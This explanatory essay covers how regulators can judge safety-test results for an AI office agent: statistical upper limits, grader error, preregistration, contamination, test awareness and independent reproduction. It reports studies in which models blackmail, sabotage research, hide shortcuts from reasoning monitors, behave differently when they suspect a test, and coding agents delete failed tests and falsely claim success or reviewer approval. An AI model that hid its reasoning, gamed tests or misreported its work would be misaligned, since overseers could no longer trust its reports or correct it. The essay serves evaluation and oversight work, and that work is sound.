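*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests that anyone reading a claim of "zero events" ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. For the office agent, the AI grader does most of the looking for harm.

If the grader catches only a share *s* of unsafe actions, regulators have to divide the upper limit on the rate of unsafe actions by *s*. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automated grader with human labels on 5,000 model responses, 146 of which people had judged harmful. The grader missed 76 of the 146, so it caught 48%. With a grader like that, 3,000 independent clean tasks would support an upper limit of about 0.2%, rather than the 0.1% that a perfect grader would support.

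The table adds these weaknesses one at a time. The figures after the first row are approximate upper limits, not estimates of what the agent does.

| Weakness added | 95% upper limit | Unsafe actions per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 60 scenarios run 50 times each, correlation 0.1 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| Cleanest of ten attempts | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| Grader catches 48% of unsafe actions | 2.2% | 220,000 |

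Dividing by an average catch rate can still underestimate the failure rate, because the grader may miss some kinds of failure more often than others. Of the 76 harmful responses that the grader missed, 63 had an educational or explanatory framing. If the office agent's grader detects every wrongful deletion but no data leaks, a clean record provides no evidence about whether the agent leaks data.

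The same grader also raised 233 false alarms, about 4.8% of the harmless responses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to adjust a threshold for both kinds of error:

adjusted threshold = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × original threshold

An agent exactly at the 0.1% threshold would score 4.84% and a perfectly safe agent would score 4.80%, a difference too small for any test of realistic size to detect. The company would need people to review every flagged transcript and remove the false alarms. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how much the grader misses.

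Asking the same model to grade each transcript ten times won't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. They allowed for up to ten new types and explicitly assumed that their audit would notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times. This gave a limit of 0.00286%, compared with 0.0004% if they had used 3/n. The higher limit still depends on the strong assumption that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times.

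### How far should a clean result change a regulator's mind?

An upper limit identifies the rates that are hard to reconcile with a clean run, but not how much more confident a regulator should be than before. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean result from a risky model divided by the chance of one from an acceptable model:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

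The regulator multiplies the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose the regulator would accept 1 unsafe action in 2,000 tasks but not 1 in 1,000, and thinks the two rates are equally likely before the test. For 3,000 independent clean tasks, the ratio is 0.22, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. If the 3,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as 508 independent ones, the probability falls only to about 44%.

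Kaur calculates how many clean trials various standards require, with the acceptable rate always half the risky one.

| Standard | Risky rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep a risky model's chance of a clean run below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

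A few hundred prompts are therefore useful evidence at a harm rate of 1%, and Kaur argues that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far. The right row depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is risky, and thinks releasing a risky model is 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one, should use the last row, which requires 9,204 clean tasks for the office agent.

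For rare harms, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum. If the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds. For an agent that wipes a client's database once in 10 million tasks, they would reduce the odds by only 0.5%. That limit is debatable, since Williams and colleagues sampled 700,000 conversations, but a million trials would only lower the threshold to about 1.4 in a million. For rates below the threshold, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark.

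More trials also can't help a test that doesn't distinguish risky models from acceptable ones. If both would fail 90% of trials, the fraction in the formula is 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, regardless of the number of trials. The same is true if neither would ever fail. But suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of risky models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team cuts the odds that a model is risky to a ninth of what they were, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts do when the risky rate is 1 in 1,000.

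An OpenAI test of extremist content may have had this weakness. In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.0% unsafe on the test, but the measured rate of unsafe replies in real ChatGPT use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Both rates are low, but a regulator could not have detected the increase from the two perfect scores. Trying a test on deliberately unsafe models can expose this weakness.

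Kaur's calculations assume that trials are roughly independent. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. And if the office agent behaves well because it detects that the firm is fake, this affects all 3,000 tasks, so running another 3,000 would add almost no evidence.

### Harms that take several steps

For some harms, the number of clean tests needed also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. For example, to steal a client's data, an agent might have to find a password, log in, copy the files and send them out. Agents rarely complete every step, so evaluators often test each step separately, with the earlier steps already done for the agent.

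*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. It calculates how many attempts in real use this record is enough for if the chance of completing the whole task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the record is enough for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the record is enough for only 10 attempts.

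A company might therefore test an agent that forgets everything between sessions and then release it with memory. The same test results would then support a much weaker claim. Even the figure of 10 assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

### What to require with the number

The company should report an upper limit alongside its result of 0 in 3,000, and say whether that limit applies only to the scenarios tested or also to similar ones. It should also give the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each, the correlation it assumed and where that figure came from, and the grader's measured error rates. Most of this is easy to disclose, but doing so would be a big change from current practice. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number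 of trials, and none with the information needed to adjust for correlation.

The regulator also needs a log of every attempt, including abandoned runs and runs on other versions or with other graders. An incomplete log is hard to detect afterwards, so the company should register its plan before testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting criteria, asks developers to publish a timestamped plan before they build the evaluation, stating what they intend to claim and how they will choose or exclude tasks. For the office agent, the plan should also fix the model version, the grader, the number of runs and the rule for passing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes such registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

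Williams and colleagues did register a plan, predicting that their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing tests. For the forecasts they registered before the model's release, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the new method were no better) was 0.13. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and the p-value fell to 0.006. After they had seen the outcomes and corrected an error, it was 0.047, and they say this result should not count as confirmation. Registration didn't prevent any of these changes, but it let readers see all three results instead of only the best one.

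Timestamping a registered plan won't by itself stop a company from running the test privately first and registering a version that passes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers register an analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the analysis to that model. In experiments with 20 models, this would have blocked about 73% of the false results that researchers could produce by adjusting prompts and settings. A regulator vetting one agent can't wait for the next model, but it can get similar protection by choosing the test scenarios itself after the company has registered its plan.

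The plan should allow some failures. An agent with a true rate of 1 unsafe action in 2,000 tasks has half the rate the company's threshold allows, yet it would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. A developer with a good agent would then have a strong reason to repeat the test until it got a clean run. If the plan instead required 20,000 independent tasks and allowed up to 12 unsafe actions, the same agent would pass 79% of the time, while an agent at the threshold of 1 in 1,000 would pass only 4% of the time. The company would still have to investigate every unsafe action and fix its cause.

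## Does the score hold outside the developer's own tests?

Even a plan with 20,000 tasks would test the agent only inside the company's invented firm, on jobs the company's engineers wrote. The regulator needs out-of-sample evidence to find out how the agent behaves anywhere else, and that evidence can come from four sources.

| Evidence from | Example for the office agent | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
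| Unseen items | 500 new jobs in the same fake firm | Whether the agent has only learned the original jobs |
| Unseen kinds of task | A week-long job in a hospital's booking system | Whether its good behaviour extends to work the engineers never imagined |
| Later models | The same test on version 3 | Whether the test still works on an agent that didn't exist when they designed it |
| Real use | A random sample of clients' sessions | Whether the rate in the test resembles the rate that clients experience |

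An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it might handle all 500 new jobs safely and still delete a hospital's bookings. New items are the easiest to get. Evidence from real use is the most relevant, but most of it arrives after release.

### Training on cases like the test

A developer that gets a bad result will usually try to train the behaviour away, and this can improve the score much more than it improves the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using three tests. Each gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

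The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar made-up dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations.

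In another dataset, the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, and there were no such traps. This dataset lowered the test score just as far with less than a twentieth as much text, and this time the audit results improved too. A regulator who saw only the two test scores, both about 1%, could not have told which model had become safer in general.

The same thing happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on the made-up dilemmas. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained differently. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test's scenarios may "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

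They think it is sensible to train on exactly the cases that matter when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak. If the office agent's developer trains it not to use passwords it finds lying around, and it stops, clients benefit. The problem arises when the company offers the improved score as evidence about every other unsafe action.

Small changes to a scenario can affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A regulator can check for this with little effort by changing names, companies and job titles in the existing tasks.

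New kinds of scenario can expose more failures. About a year after Anthropic published its first tests of this type, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These case studies can't establish how common such failures are in real use, but they do show that a near-zero failure rate on last year's scenarios doesn't rule out failures in others.

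A developer can check before release whether its test predicts behaviour on other kinds of task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum for this check in studies of how much a model helps people cause harm, which have to use harmless stand-in tasks. Results on the stand-in should predict results on similar, held-back tasks with an out-of-sample R-squared above 0.25. At that level, the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. That is a low standard for a release decision, and the paper intends it as a condition for moving on to less similar tasks, not as proof that the stand-in is good enough. The office agent's developer hasn't shown that its test meets even this minimum.

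### Leaked answers and worn-out tests

Contamination can also inflate a score. It happens when material from a test reaches the model in its training data or while it is taking the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. People had leaked answers in academic papers, blog posts and public discussions of code, so a model could come across them in its search results. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

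Leaked answers make a model look more capable on a test of ability like BrowseComp, and they could make it look safer on a safety test. If the office company published its 3,000 tasks along with notes on which actions count as unsafe, the next model might learn how to pass from them.

One precaution is to compare a model's training dates with the date the test became public. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished initial training before Anthropic first publicly described the blackmail test, so those models could not have been trained on descriptions of it.

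Descriptions of a test can be a problem even without the answers. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove information about specific tests, training environments and oversight mechanisms from their training data, which would let researchers keep publishing their methods. Cam acknowledges that the argument rests mostly on intuition and wants experiments before anyone makes formal recommendations. Filtering also would not stop an agent from looking up the test on the web while taking it.

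Tests lose value as models improve, too. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how much each item in a test helps to distinguish between models:

discriminating power = closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

An item is close to the frontier if it is neither easy nor nearly impossible for the best current models. Exposure runs from 0 for an item that is new to everyone to 1 for one that models or their developers can fully predict. Suppose a test has 10 frontier items, worth 1 each, and 90 easy items, worth 0.05 each, for a total of 14.5. If the exposure of the frontier items rises from 0 to 0.5, the total falls to 9.5. In the model, the random error in a score is inversely proportional to this total, so it grows by about half even though the 90 easy items are unchanged.

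Esposito and Zhang focus mainly on tests of ability, but safety tests can become less informative in much the same way. Once every new agent ignores the fake email with hidden instructions, that task no longer separates careful agents from careless ones, so a perfect score on it means much less than it did when half of all agents failed.

### When training hides the evidence

Many safety checks rely on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. A model may write in its reasoning that it is about to take a shortcut, such as satisfying the grader without doing the job. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

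According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

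Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, from 1,000 to 1,260. The number the model mentioned would then have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention grew from 112 to about 459. A safety metric based on what the model wrote would have improved while the behaviour got worse.

The run was small and had no part in any released model. But in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The office company could make the same mistake if it trains the agent against its AI grader and that grader reads the agent's reasoning. The count of unsafe actions might then fall only because the agent writes less about them. A count based on deleted files and sent emails would be harder to distort in this way. The regulator should ask which signals the company used in training.

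Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet, which is a good reason to keep testing old models on new benchmarks.

### Does the agent behave differently in a test?

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, up from 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, but it covers only transcripts in which the awareness shaped a choice.

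Neither percentage estimates how much safer or less safe the model looks in tests than it really is. cheema criticises Anthropic for this, arguing that its system card gives little or no indication of the effect's size, or even its direction. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does elsewhere, or it could recognise one test in ten and behave perfectly only in those.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt's first line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

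On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a separate programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The apparent progress may therefore have been mostly limited to traps that are easy to recognise.

peralice calls these results tentative, and the comparison with the added line covers only one task. The model may also have suspected a test without being told, in which case 34% is already too low. But if the pattern holds, it is a warning about later models. A developer that had measured the effect on Fable 5.1 and found almost none would have been wrong to assume the same about its successor.

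OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. Their 2026 paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

The gap may exist because the models misjudged what the test was for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures speed might ignore a warning that it would heed in a client's office. In an experiment, telling the model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results. Telling it the correct objective changed them substantially, and telling it an incorrect one changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

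A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness. If the office agent behaved like Fable 5.2 on peralice's task, it could take unsafe actions about five times as often in real use as in the test. If it behaved like the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study, it could take them less often in real use than in the test. The company has to measure the difference for its own agent and repeat the measurement for each new version.

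### Keeping tests hidden and fresh

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep test items away from developers. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that does this, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). As NIST (2026) describes it, outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral host and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

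NIST's AITE programme can't yet help regulators assess the office agent, because none of its first three tests measures whether an agent respects permissions. According to NIST, those tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme aims for hundreds of tests, but it started with these three and results from a single model. Participation is voluntary. The *AITE FAQ* also cautions readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, at least until the programme includes many more datasets and tasks.

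Secrecy has limits of its own. A developer can still submit many versions and keep the best score, as some companies did on Chatbot Arena. And an agent that has never seen a task may still recognise it as a test. Esposito and Zhang recommend that test-makers keep the items secret and replace them regularly, but publish how they write, check and score them. That seems right, because outsiders can then criticise the method without exposing the items. (Who should run a hidden test is a question of independence.)

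An agent can't have trained on tasks written after its training ended. But the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the company should run an earlier agent on both sets. Suppose version 1 committed 2 unsafe actions per 1,000 old tasks and 6 per 1,000 new ones. If version 2 commits 3 per 1,000 new tasks, it has halved version 1's rate on those tasks, even though 3 is higher than version 1's rate on the old ones.

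Good new test tasks are expensive to write. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing tasks that still challenge the best models rises faster and faster as the models improve. They expect private test-makers to invest too little because most of the benefit goes to others, so they call for public funding. A regulator that requires new tests should expect to pay for some of them. Otherwise, developers may reword the old ones.

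Tests built from real usage address a different weakness, which is that test settings can be artificial. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, in which the company samples conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the unreleased model respond in them. Because the conversations look natural, the new model is less likely to recognize a test and behave better because of it. Williams and colleagues used this method for their GPT-5.4 forecasts.

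The method needs records of an earlier model's use, so the first developer of an office agent would have nothing to replay. The records also cover only what people asked of the old model, so if clients trust the new agent with tasks they never gave its predecessor, the sample won't include them. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, since someone has to recreate the client's files and accounts as they were, and any difference may allow the agent to detect the test.

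According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI uses this method alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers look for failures.

### Counting what went wrong

After release, a regulator can compare scores with incidents. If agents with worse scores also cause more damage per task, the metric has some predictive value. Researchers compared bone density with fractures in the same way, but they had far more data.

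Developers and testers have started to disclose incidents. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

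Published cases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for calculating rates. Some come from testing rather than from clients' offices, including those Moon (2026) covered in September in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. The number of cases also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. A cluster in May and June might mean the agents were worse in those months, or only that somebody checked them more carefully then.

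Suppose one company's agent causes 100 incidents in a year, and the company notices 80 and reports them all. A second company's agent causes 400, but that company notices only 80 and reports 40. In the public record the second agent looks twice as safe, although it caused four times as many incidents. If the first agent also did ten times as much work, its incident rate per task was one fortieth of the second's. A regulator who validated metrics against the published counts would favour one that ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

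Judging companies by the incidents they report penalizes honesty, since the company that looks hardest for incidents gets the worst record. A regulator should treat a report of no incidents as missing data unless the company can show how it searched.

Sampling real sessions avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to file a report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

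If the sessions were independent, a 2% rate across 8,600 of them would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, which is precise enough to compare with a test score. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so they may not be typical. A false claim of success also doesn't necessarily cause damage, because the user may notice it and fix the code.

Even with perfect incident records, a regulator would have few agents to compare. With only four, a metric that ranked them at random would still have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of their incident rates. Stronger evidence has to come from predictions across many releases.

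### Predictions filed before the results

At a minimum, the regulator should ask the office agent's developer for:

- a list of the training data that resembles the test, the signals that training rewarded or penalised, and the date training ended
- results on at least 500 tasks written after that date, with an earlier agent's results on the old and new tasks
- results on at least one kind of work that the developer did not train or test for
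- a measurement of how much the agent's behaviour changes when it has reason to think it is in a test, and in which direction
- a plan to check a random sample of real tasks after release, along with the number of incidents, the number of tasks performed and a description of how the company looked for incidents

The company should add a prediction for each new set of results to the plan it registers, so that it can't decide afterwards that hospital bookings were never a fair test of an office agent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes store such plans in secure repositories and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. The company could then keep sensitive test plans confidential but couldn't revise them unnoticed.

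A prediction has to be specific enough for results to refute it. The company claims fewer than 1 unsafe action in 1,000 tasks, so reviewers should find fewer than about 20 unsafe actions in 20,000 randomly chosen real tasks. The company could agree in advance that 30 or more would refute the claim. If the tasks are independent and the reviewers miss nothing, an agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach 30 about 2% of the time, while an agent with twice that rate would do so about 96% of the time. The filing should also state what the company will do if the count reaches 30, such as withdrawing the agent's permission to delete files until the company finds the cause.

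## What should independent reproduction involve?

Nobody can test the company's predictions about real use until clients have the agent. An external evaluator can check the 0 in 3,000 straight away, and has four ways to do it:

- regrade the company's logs, by scoring the same 3,000 transcripts again
- rerun the test with the company's own tasks, code and grader
- rebuild the test from its written description, without the company's code
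- replicate the claim with tasks and methods of its own

Regrading, rerunning and rebuilding are all forms of reproduction.

### What each check can catch

Regrading takes the least work because nobody has to run the agent. It can reveal a grader that overlooks misused passwords, or a mistake in the count. At ten minutes each, all 3,000 transcripts would take one person 500 hours, and a random sample of 300 would take 50. But the evaluator depends on the company for the transcripts, and regrading wouldn't reveal whether staff had removed 40 bad runs.

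Rerunning the evaluation avoids this problem because the evaluator produces its own transcripts. It can also show that the clean result was luck, or that it came from a different version of the agent. But it can't reveal an error in the code, because the evaluator runs the same code. JPMorgan's 2012 spreadsheet, which divided by a sum instead of an average, would have given the same low value-at-risk figure to anyone who reran it on the same data.

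Someone who rebuilt that model from a description that said "average" would have got a different answer. Rebuilding also exposes important details that nobody wrote down. Suppose the company's prompt tells the agent that a supervisor reviews every deletion, but the write-up omits this. The rebuilt test might record 12 unsafe actions where the company recorded none. One sentence can have that much effect, as peralice found when a single line about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 take far fewer forbidden shortcuts. Rebuilding is slow, and it is most worthwhile when other developers plan to adopt the metric, since they will work from the same description.

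None of these checks would reveal that the tasks were too easy or too unlike office work. The evaluator has to replicate the claim to find that out, perhaps by hiring people to attack the agent or by watching it work for a week in a copy of a real firm. If the agent does well there too, the evidence is much stronger, because two very different tests are less likely to share a flaw, though they still can if, for instance, the same AI model grades both.

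### The reproduction file

Official guidance covers much of what the company should keep. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices, and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, still linked to that draft in *Best Practice*, its July guide for outside evaluators.

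The table adapts the guidance to the office agent.

| Check | What the company should hand over |
|---|---|
| Regrading | Every transcript, with tool calls and changes to files; the grader's version, instructions and own logs; every excluded run and the reason for excluding it |
| Rerunning | The exact model version and who hosted it; full prompts; tools and memory; settings and computing budget per task; active safeguards; the code version and a copy of the fake firm |
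| Rebuilding | The definition of an unsafe action; the rules for writing and scoring tasks; the settings that staff tried and discarded, with reasons |
| Replication | The claim and its context of use; access to the version that the company tested; enough time and computing to test it |

The host matters because, as the network warns, two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example if one stores the weights less precisely to save money. The computing budget matters because an agent that runs out early may never reach the step where it would have misbehaved. Outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, so the evaluator can't expect its transcripts to match the company's and has to compare rates.

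The network also wants evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final. For the office agent, the regulator could use these labels to tell a crashed run from one with an unwelcome result, provided staff added them before seeing the score.

The network also recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one set of test items and report results on another, with 20% to 30% of the items reserved for the final result. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set matters more. This recommendation is harder for the office company to follow because it has only 60 scenarios. The 12 to 18 it would reserve are too few to support any claim about rare failures, so it would have to write more.

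The guide also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a badly hosted model. But an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the two results disagree will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. It would be safer to record the first complete result before comparing it with the developer's, and to log every later correction.

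The network's guide doesn't cover tests of agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, and the office agent's test is both, although the network says that many of its practices also apply to agents. The guide also gives no figure for how much two runs of the same test normally differ, so the regulator would have to decide how large a difference should cause concern.

### When two results disagree

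Suppose the evaluator reruns all 3,000 tasks and finds 4 unsafe actions. It is tempting to conclude that the company hid something. But if the agent's true rate was the same in both runs and the failures were independent, each of the four was equally likely to turn up in either run. The chance that all four turned up in the evaluator's run is

(1/2)^4 = 1/16 ≈ 6%

That probability is too high to accuse anyone of misreporting. With eight unsafe actions it would be 0.4%, and the regulator should ask for an explanation. But if all eight came from one scenario, they would be little stronger evidence than a single unsafe action.

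Four unsafe actions are still enough to undermine the company's claim. Across both runs, the agent took 4 unsafe actions in 6,000 tasks, or about 0.7 per 1,000. The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 1.5 per 1,000, which is above the company's threshold. Even if the company reported its own run honestly, the combined results no longer justify release.

Tests can also disagree because they count different things, as happened when the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. Before a replication starts, the company and the evaluator should agree on what counts as an unsafe action and what result would refute the claim.

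### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Analysts can reach quite different figures from the same data. METR encountered this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in one of the most detailed outside checks of a developer's number so far.

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

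A measurement of 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but a reader of the public version would have pictured a smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

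METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

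Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Reporting only 1.9 and its interval would have made the estimate look much more certain than it was.

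METR's analysis was closest to regrading, since it used records that Anthropic supplied. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could recompute the trend but not rerun the tests behind the newest scores.

### What readers could check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other developers.

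Outsiders could still run Anthropic's released models on public benchmarks and compare the results with the published trend. They could see how the estimate moved when METR changed its method. They also had a table listing which kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Outsiders could not test the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders also could not judge METR's belief that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, because some of the evidence for it was redacted.

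The agreement usefully gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Without that right, readers might have thought the benchmark index was METR's main evidence, when it was mostly the part METR could show. Another term worked badly because it let Anthropic drop a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, midway through and before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer that can withdraw a question partway through has considerable control over the findings, even if it never edits the text.

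### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
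|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

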